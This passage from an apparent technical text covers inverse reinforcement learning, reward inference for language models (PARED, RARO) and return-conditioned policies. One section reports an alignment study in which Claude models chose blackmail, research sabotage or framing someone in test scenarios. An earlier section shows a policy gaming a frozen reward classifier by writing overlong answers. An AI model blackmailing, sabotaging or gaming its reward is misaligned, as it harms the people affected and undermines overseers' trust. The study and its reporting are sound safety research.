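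We would normally use Occam's razor to reject the second explanation as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both signs takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed explanation is almost exactly as simple as the original. Some useless explanations are even simpler. Given any planner and reward, a short program can work out the behaviour, and another short step can turn that behaviour into the explanation that the agent "wants nothing and just does this" or "wants to do exactly this, and succeeds perfectly". These explanations can therefore never be much more complex than the simplest one.

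A sensible account of a person, by contrast, has to specify many biases in detail. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant large number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would include how strong the effect is and for whom. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity favours the useless explanations.

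The paper also gives a more natural example. Alice is playing poker and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better cards. The two aims are opposites, but in both cases she acts rationally given what she believes.

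### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a human observer could work out what Alice wants by watching her play other hands, especially ones where she knows Bob's cards. But they point out that the observer would be assuming that Alice tends to do what gets her what she wants, at least when the situation is clear. Asking her has the same problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and we learn from it only if we assume that she mostly means what she says.

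Other replies concern how to measure simplicity. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a suitably contrived language the sensible explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, although nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. They also consider counting running time, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Neither helps much, because somebody can rewrite a useless explanation to satisfy it, for instance by using one such explanation in half of all situations and another in the rest.

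The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sensible explanations are complex. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, and that the same person's judgement changes with the order of the questions. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the reward.

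A reward can still be inferred from behaviour with an explicit assumption about the expert. For example, requiring $\beta$ to be positive excludes the reversed explanation of the 100 choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree about each other's aims, and so must share many of these assumptions. They hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data.

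It isn't yet clear how small that number can be. One approach starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adapts it to the person's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this approach promising, but Skalse and Abate report that an experimental study of learned planners ran into significant practical difficulties. They also cite evidence that a more accurate model of the expert reduces the error in the inferred reward, so even a partial improvement to the model is useful, although their theorems rule out guarantees.

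### Checking an inferred reward

An inferred reward should at least predict the expert's behaviour. We can test this by comparing its log loss on held-out trajectories with that of a clone. In the route example, the reward's log loss was 1.38 and the clone's was 0.50, which suggested that a feature was missing. A low log loss doesn't prove that the reward is right, because every reward in an ambiguous set has the same log loss.

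The next step is to refit the reward with slightly different assumptions about the discount factor, the dynamics and the expert's reliability, and then optimise a policy for each version under the conditions where the imitator will work. If the resulting policies agree, the uncertainty about the reward may not matter for this purpose, but if they choose different actions in the same situation, the recorded behaviour isn't enough to determine which action is right.

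Observing the expert under changed conditions is more informative. It helps to write down what the inferred reward predicts before looking at the new records, and to include situations in which the previously best action is unavailable, since those reveal how the expert ranks the alternatives. A few choices where the expert's preference is clear, such as avoiding a collision, are also useful. If the inferred reward has the wrong sign for one of these, the assumed planner is at fault, and fitting the same data for longer will only make the wrong answer more precise.

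## Learning rewards from written demonstrations

Practising with an inferred reward can teach a robot to return to the expert's path. Such practice is less useful for a language model, because nothing unexpected happens while it writes alone and it usually can't delete a bad token. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, therefore doubt that the usual argument for practice, learning to recover from mistakes, applies to language models that can't backtrack. The case for inferring a reward from written answers then depends mainly on whether the reward is simpler than the behaviour.

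### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

In one sense, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already infers a reward. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that SFT is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that adjusts action values instead of the reward itself.

Before choosing a token, a language model computes a score for every candidate, called a logit. The proof treats this logit as the softened value $Q(s,a)$ from the previous section. Then

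$$V(s) = \ln\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \ln \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Since there is only one possible next state $s'$, the reward for a token is $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximises the expert's total reward minus $\ln Z$, and in a deterministic world $\ln Z$ is the value of the starting state, $V(s_1)$. If the value after the last token is zero, the terms rearrange to give

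$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1})\big] - V(s_1) \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_h)\big] \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\ln\pi(a_h \mid s_h).$$

The right-hand side is minus the log loss, so fitting the reward and minimising the log loss are the same problem.

Suppose the expert's answer is "Paris" followed by the end-of-sequence token. At the start, "Paris" has a logit of 2 and the only alternative, "Lyon", has 0. After "Paris", the end token has a logit of 1 and a comma has 0.

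- The values of the two states are $\ln(e^2+1) \approx 2.13$ and $\ln(e+1) \approx 1.31$.
- The reward is 2 − 1.31 = 0.69 for "Paris" and 1 for the end token, or 1.69 in total.
- The total reward minus the starting value is 1.69 − 2.13 = −0.44.
- The log probabilities of the two tokens are −0.13 and −0.31, which also add up to −0.44.

The records don't determine this reward uniquely. Adding 5 to both logits after "Paris" changes no probability, but it lowers the reward for writing "Paris" by 5 and raises the reward for the next token by 5. This is potential shaping again. The log probability of a token also differs from this reward only by potential shaping, so Li and colleagues could use it as the reward without estimating $V$.

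Optimising that reward with the matching entropy bonus would only reproduce the fine-tuned model. Without the bonus, the reward favours short answers, because every extra token adds a log probability that is zero or negative. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the log probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \ln\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \ln\pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

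A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half of training gets a reward of 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.3 to 0.1 gets −1.10. Reinforcement learning with this reward in effect pushes the model further in the direction training was already taking it.

They tested the method on four pretrained models with four to eight billion parameters, using the same 100,000 prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the new model's answers to the SFT model's in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three sets of prompts. Without the halfway baseline, this fell to between 40% and 51%. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer instead of token by token usually worked less well, and on Mistral 7B it did slightly worse than SFT.

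In one test, they changed a correct overtime pay calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere, which is encouraging, but this is a single example. They also proved that an inferred reward is about as accurate as the policy, although the proof requires penalizing large rewards, which ordinary SFT doesn't do.

### Why a detour through a reward can help

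It is surprising that this works, since the reward came entirely from a model trained on the same demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues studied the same puzzle in learning from preferences, where people compare pairs of answers. One approach trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of this kind, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The other approach fits a reward model to the comparisons, samples new answers from the policy, and trains the policy on the reward model's scores for them. Fitting a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any, and sampling from the policy can't add any either.

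The two approaches provably give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and the optimisation is exact. A similar result holds for demonstrations. One method raises the probability of the expert's answers and lowers the probability of the model's own samples. In the method's simplest form, lowering the probability of the samples has no effect on average, because a model's probabilities add up to one, so the method is the same as SFT.

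In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, using DPO for both approaches so that a difference in optimiser could not account for the results. For the indirect approach, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new training pair. The indirect approach did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data. They then tested several possible explanations.

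| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The indirect approach trains for longer | Use the same number of training steps | The gap remained |
| It stays closer to the starting model | Use the same penalty for moving away | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly triple the training set with new prompts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Take all the training summaries from one policy | The reward model still improved a policy already trained with DPO |
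| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | Compare them with rewards computed from a policy's token probabilities | They did, but they were also better on familiar answers, so the cause must lie elsewhere |

The remaining explanation is the generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. For example, in the puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, checking that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 takes three operations, but finding it may take many attempts. If training needs fewer examples to find simpler functions, it can learn a good checker from fewer examples than it would need to learn a good generator. The checker contains no new information, but it narrows the search, because reinforcement learning then considers only policies that do well according to some simple checker, whereas direct training has to consider all policies.

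This predicts no advantage when checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the indirect approach added at most about one percentage point. In the second, they scored summaries by word overlap with a particular human-written one. Checking a summary this way requires knowing the human-written one, which is also enough to produce it. On this task the indirect approach added nothing, while more direct training still helped slightly.

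Both predictions held, which supports the explanation more strongly than if it had been fitted to the results afterwards. But two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in many ways, and all the experiments used preferences on one kind of task. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations, but they did not test this.

### When many answers are correct

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning weakens as the class $\Pi$ of possible experts grows, and for written answers this class can be very large. If each of 1,000 questions has two correct answers, a single rule for correctness allows $2^{1000}$ different experts, even if each expert always gives the same answer to the same question. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, therefore assume that the rule, rather than the expert, belongs to a small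 class $\mathcal{R}$. The expert can then be anyone who answers correctly.

Two small examples show that minimising log loss can fail under this weaker assumption. In one, every question has the possible answers 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules: either only 0 is correct, or both answers are. The first rule is the true one. Every demonstrated answer is 0, which is compatible with both rules. If any policy that is correct under either rule is allowed, then a policy that outputs 0 on every question in the demonstrations and 1 on every new question has a perfect log loss but gets every new question wrong.

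Log loss can select a false rule even with a smaller policy class, such as one policy per rule that picks evenly among the answers the rule allows. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true rule allows eleven of them, a false rule allows ten, and the only answer they share is the one the expert always gives. The false rule's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/10, while the true rule's policy gives it 1/11, so log loss selects the false rule. The selected policy is right only a tenth of the time.

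Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a weight for every rule, starting at 1. It does the following for each question in turn.

1. Give the answer with the most weight behind it, adding up the weights of all the rules that allow it.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight of every rule that forbids it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every rule that allows the expert's answer but forbids the learner's own.

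The learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, even though it gets no feedback on whether its own answer was correct. Its own answer had at least as much weight behind it as the expert's, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total never grows. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, which never forbids an expert's answer. After $M$ mistakes, that weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$, so $M$ is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$.

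With a million rules, that means at most 19 mistakes. A plain majority vote among the rules that fit the data so far could make nearly half a million. In both small examples, the learner answers correctly from the first question because it picks the answer that both rules allow.

The learner only needs to give answers that are correct under the true rule. It doesn't imitate the expert's distribution of answers, and it may never work out which rule is true, much as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm could match a driver's return without finding the driver's reward.

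The method isn't practical in this form because it needs a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a reward model. The examples of failure are also extreme, since a pretrained model that has seen only 0 as an answer would be unlikely to switch to 1 on every new question. They show that correct demonstrations alone don't justify SFT, which also needs an expert whose habits the model can learn, or pretraining that makes up for the difference.

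### A reward with eight named features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes a practical method called PARED, which adapts the classifier approach of generative adversarial imitation to whole responses and a short list of features.

1. Collect expert responses, and let the current policy answer the same prompts.
2. Describe every response by eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, its length, and the shares of five topics in it. Another language model supplies the two scores.
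3. Fit a logistic classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a response came from the expert. Its inputs are the eight features, their squares and their products in pairs, which makes 44 weights.
4. Use $\ln D$ as the reward. If the classifier gives a response a 20% chance of being the expert's, its reward is −1.61, and at 80% it is −0.22.
5. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Refit the classifier on recent responses as the policy changes.

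The expert in the main experiment was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 responses, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own classifier, but a single policy, based on the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, served both. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which another language model chose the trained policy's answer over the original model's.

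| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| PARED alone | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| PARED after SFT | 85.8 | 65.5 |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0 | not reported |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 72.4 | not reported |
| The same scores as the reward, after SFT | 73.8 | not reported |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone did no better than optimising the average of the two scores, which requires no expert responses. After SFT, however, optimising PARED's inferred reward improved the model, whereas optimising the raw scores made it worse. With 500 demonstrations, PARED alone beat SFT, probably because fitting 44 weights takes far fewer examples than training a whole language model. The two scores also draw on another model, so PARED uses information about helpfulness and harmlessness that the demonstrations don't contain.

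The pattern varied in other settings. With a different model, Gemma 3, PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, while optimising the raw scores after SFT reached 75.9%. On another set of prompts, with demonstrations by a different expert, PARED alone reached 71.7% and PARED after SFT reached 66.6%.

Wiliński and colleagues also used the reward without further training to choose the best of 16 answers from another model. The classifiers were good at recognising the expert, with an AUC (the probability that a random expert response scores higher than a random response from the model) of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. But the chosen answer beat a randomly picked one in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. Distinguishing an expert's responses from a model's is a different task from ranking several answers from one model, and these 16 answers were often very similar.

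### The length shortcut

Because the features have names, we can see what the classifier rewards. Before reinforcement learning, it gave positive weight to length for both audiences. Wiliński and colleagues then froze the classifier and trained the SFT model against it. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's responses nearly always scored as more expert-like than the expert's own. The win rate was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% from SFT alone.

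When the classifier was refitted during training, responses stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. Longer answers no longer received a higher reward once the classifier had been trained on the policy's overlong answers.

Leaving length out of the feature list worked almost as well. Without it, PARED after SFT reached 83.7% with a frozen classifier and 84.6% with refitting. PARED alone rose from 72.1% to 84.6%, which is above SFT. Its apparent weakness without SFT therefore came largely from including length as a feature, which was a bad choice.

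Anyone using such a reward should track the AUC and the raw features during training. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier no longer distinguishes the policy from the expert, but one far below 0.5 means that the policy is producing something the classifier scores too highly.

### A critic that compares answers

A short list of features is easy to inspect but can't describe what makes a proof correct. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) instead use a language model as the critic, in a method called RARO. The same model is also the policy, which reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic is given that answer and the expert's, unlabelled, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward for picking correctly, and the policy receives one when the critic picks wrongly. Each receives a partial reward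 for a tie.

The tie option matters when the policy becomes nearly as good as the expert. Without it, the critic would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. In one of the tested settings, a tie is worth 0.55 to the critic, so it should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie option lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.3% to 38.6%, and judging answers one at a time lowered it to 36.9%.

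RARO also addresses a problem that ordinary SFT can't, which is that experts usually record their answers but not the reasoning behind them. To compute the log loss for a model that reasons first, we would have to add up the probability of the expert's answer over every possible line of reasoning, and there are far too many. A reward for the final answer avoids this sum, because the model can try different lines of reasoning and learn which ones lead to expert-like answers.

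On puzzles that ask for 24 from four numbers, the small model reached 54.4% with RARO, 40.7% with SFT and 57.7% with reinforcement learning from a program that checks the answer. The model trained with RARO had learned to try combinations and backtrack when a result was too high, so a language model can recover from a mistake by writing the correction. On the mathematics problems, RARO reached 41.3%, compared with 50.9% for reinforcement learning with a real checker. This larger shortfall fits the generation–verification gap, because checking a mathematical answer often means solving the problem.

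On poetry, where no program can check the result, GPT-5 judged the poem by a seven-billion-parameter model trained with RARO better than the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% for SFT.

The three methods differ most in where the reward comes from and how it can go wrong.

| | Source of the reward | Changes during reinforcement learning? | What went wrong without a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
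| Li and colleagues | Changes in token probabilities during SFT | No | Favoured short answers without the halfway baseline |
| PARED | A classifier with eight named features | Yes | Favoured long answers when frozen |
| RARO | A critic that compares whole answers | Yes | Lost accuracy when the critic no longer trained on older answers |

### Demonstrations that include reasons

Experts can also write down why they acted as they did. Training on those explanations is still supervised fine-tuning, since the explanations are more tokens to predict, but they supply information that researchers would otherwise have to infer through inverse reinforcement learning. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone may think blackmail is wrong, fear being caught, or not have noticed the opportunity, and its action is the same in each case.

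*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at the AI company Anthropic, tested how much this matters. Its tests gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model originally took the unethical option 22% of the time.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples with extra instructions about values, such as honesty and respect for rules, and removed the instructions before training. In these examples, the assistant still behaved well but discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with equal numbers of examples gave similar results.

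In an even less similar dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice achieved the same improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of the dilemmas with reasons, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

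That assessment matters because training on situations like the test can improve the test score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such situations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A test set drawn from the same kind of situation as the training data would not have revealed this misbehaviour.

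These experiments don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of other improvements in the responses. In the final step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Leaving out this step raised the rate of misbehaviour to 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation. The evidence that carefully written responses generalise better is stronger than the evidence that reasons alone cause the difference.

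Training on poor explanations can also reduce accuracy. Cai and colleagues had the untrained model write a rationale for each expert answer, then trained it on both. On the mathematics problems, this raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score from 42.3% with answers alone to 48.6%, but lowered the three-billion-parameter model's score from 39.0% to 32.3%. On the number puzzles, accuracy fell from 40.7% to 12.5%. The untrained model could solve only 2% of those puzzles, so it was unlikely to explain the solutions well. Solving them also consists mostly of trying combinations, and a rationale written around a known answer probably leaves out the ones that failed.

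## Asking for a goal or a return

A goal- or return-conditioned policy can learn even from trajectories that missed their original goal. A drive meant for the airport that ended at the station is still a good demonstration of reaching the station, and a slow drive is a good demonstration of driving slowly.

### The procedure

1. Label every recorded step with an outcome. For a return-conditioned policy, this is the total reward from that step to the end of the trajectory. For a goal-conditioned policy, it is a state that the trajectory reached later.
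2. Train a model with log loss to predict the recorded action from the state and the label.
3. At run time, give the model the current state and the outcome you want, and carry out the action it chooses.
4. Subtract the reward that arrives from the requested return, and go back to step 3. (A requested goal stays the same.)

A recorded trajectory with rewards of 2, 0 and 3 has return labels of 5, 3 and 3. If somebody later requests a return of 5 and the first action earns 1, the requested return for the next step is 4.

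This is called hindsight labelling, because nobody can attach the labels until the trajectory has ended. At each step, every later place on the route counts as a goal the driver reached, so a drive of 600 steps provides 179,700 goal labels.

Goal labels leave out how long the trip took. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) points out that hindsight labels suit maximising the probability of reaching a goal, but not reaching it quickly. A driver who circled the station twice before parking is treated as just as good an example as one who drove straight there. The labels also leave out where the driver originally meant to go. As *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) argues, the failed trip to the airport is evidence that some of its turns were wrong for the airport, and ordinary relabelling discards that evidence.

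### From reward commands to RvS

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed treating rewards as commands. The model takes the desired reward as an input and predicts actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards. A command can include a time limit, which deals with the driver who circles the station. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) trained agents this way in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*.

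*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) used the idea in a loop. The program requests a return, runs the policy, labels the new trajectory with the return it achieved, retrains on recent trajectories, and raises its requests. The paper justifies this by finding the mixture of trajectories that has the highest average return while staying close to the existing mixture. The solution multiplies the probability of each trajectory by $e^{Z/\lambda}$, where $Z$ is its return and $\lambda$ controls how far the mixture may move. This factor is the same for all trajectories with the same return, so it changes how often each return occurs but not the distribution of trajectories given that return. The model can therefore learn with ordinary log loss, and the improvement comes from requesting higher returns.

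Kumar, Peng and Levine found that the network could ignore the request if it was just another input number. Letting the request multiply the signals inside the network worked much better, but the results were still significantly worse than those of the best reinforcement learning of the time. *Learning to Reach Goals* used a similar loop for goals, collecting trajectories, relabelling them with the goals they reached, and cloning them.

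In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model once on a fixed set of records, without collecting new ones. The model is a transformer of the kind used for language, and it takes three tokens per step (the remaining return, the state and the action). In most tests, it predicted the next action from the last 20 to 50 steps. On nine sets of recordings from simulated running robots, where 100 is an expert's score, it averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for plain cloning and 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that estimates the value of each action.

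*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", replaced the transformer with a plain two-layer network that receives only the current state and the requested outcome. Across a wide range of simulated navigation, locomotion and robot-arm tasks, this network was competitive with both transformers and value-based methods, so the transformer was less important than the earlier results had suggested. Network size and the choice between goals and returns mattered more. The best networks were larger than usual for imitation, probably because one policy has to represent good, mediocre and bad behaviour at once.

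For returns, Emmons and colleagues used the average reward per step over the remaining time, counting any steps lost to an early end as zero reward. Otherwise, a robot that took ten good steps and fell over would get the same label as one that kept walking.

History may still help when a single observation leaves out important information. On the Atari game Pong, Decision Transformer's score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 when it was given only the latest step. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history lets the model identify which of several policies produced the actions.

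### What the model learns

With unlimited records and a flexible enough model, log loss leads to the actual frequency of each action among the records with the same state and label. Write $\pi_b$ for the behaviour policy and $z$ for the outcome. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(a \mid s, z) = \frac{P(a, z \mid s)}{P(z \mid s)} = \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(z \mid s, a)}{P(z \mid s)}.$$

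This is Bayes' rule applied to the 100 records. It reweights each action by how likely the outcome was after that action compared with how likely it was on average.

Suppose that at the junction where 80% of recorded drivers turned right, 70% of those drivers arrived within twelve minutes, compared with 20% of those who turned left. Then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all drivers turned right and arrived in time, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% turned left and arrived in time, for a total of 60%. A policy conditioned on arriving in time turns right with probability 0.56/0.60, or about 93%.

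The policy still turns left 7% of the time, although turning right is clearly better, because conditioning only shifts the drivers' habits towards the better action. An action that nobody took keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. The chance of the outcome after each action also depends on what the recorded drivers did next. If everyone who turned left then stopped for coffee, turning left looks slow even if the road is fast.

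### When the outcome was partly luck

The formula correctly describes the records. Using it as a policy requires a further assumption, that the outcome was the actor's doing.

In a deterministic world this holds. Every recorded sequence of actions that led to the requested outcome will lead to it again from the same starting point, and the conditioned policy chooses only among those sequences. In a random world, a trajectory also depends on how the world responded. Among the records with outcome $z$, those responses have the probabilities

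$$P(s_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, a_t, z),$$

but when the policy runs, the world responds with $P(s_{t+1} \mid \text{history}, a_t)$. If the two are equal at every step, running the policy reproduces the recorded trajectories that had outcome $z$, and the request succeeds every time. Paster and colleagues proved that the converse also holds. Given unlimited data and a perfect model that uses the whole history, a policy can reliably achieve a recorded outcome if and only if knowing that outcome tells us nothing extra about how the world responded.

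Their gambling task, with its certain reward of 1 and two gambles, fails this test. The recorded player chose each of the three actions equally often. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its losses average −6. Among the records with a return of 1, the certain action therefore appears twice as often as the gamble, and a policy asked for 1 earns

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

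More data would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong proportions. The derivation by Kumar, Peng and Levine has the same weakness in random environments, because it raises the probability of lucky trajectories as if the policy could change the odds.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average that doesn't depend on its luck.

1. Sort the trajectories into groups. A group should help one network to predict the actor's choices but must not help another network to predict how the world responded.
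2. Compute the average return of each group.
3. Train a conditioned policy with these averages as labels.

In the gambling task, each action can form its own group. The certain action is then labelled 1 and the gamble −2.5, so a policy asked for 1 always chooses the certain action.

The other two tasks were Connect Four against an opponent who avoids the rightmost column 20% of the time, and a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. Part of the Connect Four data came from a player who always used the rightmost column, a strategy that wins if the opponent doesn't block it. The table shows each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.

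| | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives return conditioning's best result on Connect Four as 0.2 in its text but 0.8 elsewhere. ESPER scores highest with either figure, but the comparison between the other two methods depends on which one is right. On 2048, training on all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve return conditioning, which is what the theorem would suggest.

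ESPER requires a decent model of how the world responds, and its two networks train against each other, which can be unstable. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original labels and adds a critic, a separate model that estimates an action's average return. The critic pushes the policy away from actions whose average return falls short of the requested return.

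Reaching a goal can also depend on luck. A driver who reached the station in time because every light was green is a poor example to copy. A model can also wrongly treat a requested outcome as evidence about facts it can't see, which is a problem of hidden context.

### Near-determinism and coverage

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how much randomness return conditioning can tolerate. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each action has its usual result except with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of recorded trajectories, from any given starting state, whose return equals the request. If the policy subtracts rewards from the request as they arrive, then with unlimited data

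$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the policy achieves any return that appears in the records. Otherwise, rare returns are a problem because most of them may be due to unusual luck. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001, the bound is 12 points if one trajectory in ten has the requested return. If only one in a hundred does, the bound rises to 102 points, which is useless because the maximum return is 100.

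Asking for a different return doesn't always help. Suppose a good action gives a return of 1 nine times in ten, a bad one gives 1 once in ten, and both otherwise give 0, but the recorded actor chose the bad action 90% of the time. Then 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all records show the good action with a return of 1, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% show the bad action with a return of 1. A policy asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and gets an average return of 0.5, which is better than the actor's 0.18 but short of the 0.9 available. The only other possible request is 0, which would do worse.

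High returns may also be missing from the records. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices in a row, each between a right answer worth one point and a wrong answer worth nothing, and the recorded actor guesses every time. In 1,000 trajectories the best total will usually be 16 or 17, and a perfect 20 occurs about once in a million trajectories. A policy asked for 16 gets each answer right 80% of the time and scores 16. But someone who compared the two answers to each question would usually know all 20 right answers after about ten trajectories.

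Labelling a trajectory as a whole uses such records poorly because the label mixes the results of all the choices. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task in which the number of trajectories needed to improve on the recorded behaviour grows like $10^{H/2}$. They also tested a less artificial case, in which a point moves around a plane and earns 1 in a central area but loses 1 in a ring around it. The data came from a random walk, which spends more time in the ring than in the centre. The return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the centre, because many more trajectories then had informative returns.

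### Joining the good halves of two trajectories

Sometimes no recorded trajectory is good from start to finish, but parts of different trajectories could be joined into a good one. The following example has the same structure as one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Reaching the beach is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0.

- Drivers who start at home go to the park half the time and to the bridge half the time. From the bridge they always go to the market.
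- Drivers who start at the station go to the bridge and then to the beach.

A driver at home could earn 1 by driving to the bridge and then following the second group. But no driver who started at home ever earned 1, so the records don't define what to do when a driver there requests 1. A request for 0 leads to the bridge half the time. No reward has arrived by then, so the request is still 0, and the policy continues to the market.

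Changing the request to 1 at the bridge would get the driver to the beach, but the standard procedure doesn't make this change. Even with the change, a transformer that takes the whole route into account may fail, because nobody in the records went from home to the bridge to the beach.

Value-based methods solve this by working backwards. The best action at the bridge leads to the beach, so the bridge has a value of 1. Driving from home to the bridge therefore also has a value of 1, regardless of where the drivers from home went next. Each update uses one recorded step and the best estimated value of the next state, so the steps can come from different trajectories.

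Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested neural networks on recordings of a moving point. In some trajectories the point moved only upwards from the start, and in others it began further along and went on to the goal. The two-layer RvS policy succeeded and Decision Transformer failed, but the RvS policy had not really planned a route. When asked for an unfamiliar return, it defaulted to the usual behaviour in the data, which happened to lead to the path of the second group of trajectories. It also failed once the researchers added trajectories that went right from the start.

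Asking for goals can make it easier to join parts of different recordings. Somebody who knows the map can ask for the bridge first and then the beach, and the records contain good examples of both parts. Emmons and colleagues tested goal conditioning on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze. Conditioning on the goal's location beat every value-based method in their comparison, even without intermediate goals. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments on larger versions of the mazes, return-conditioned policies failed badly. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, attribute the difference to the fact that navigation splits naturally into shorter trips. The user has to know that the task has this structure, whereas a value-based method can discover it from the rewards.

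### Choosing what to request

If nobody in the records achieved the requested return from the current state, the formula for the conditioned policy becomes 0/0. The network still outputs an action, but the action now depends on how the network generalises.

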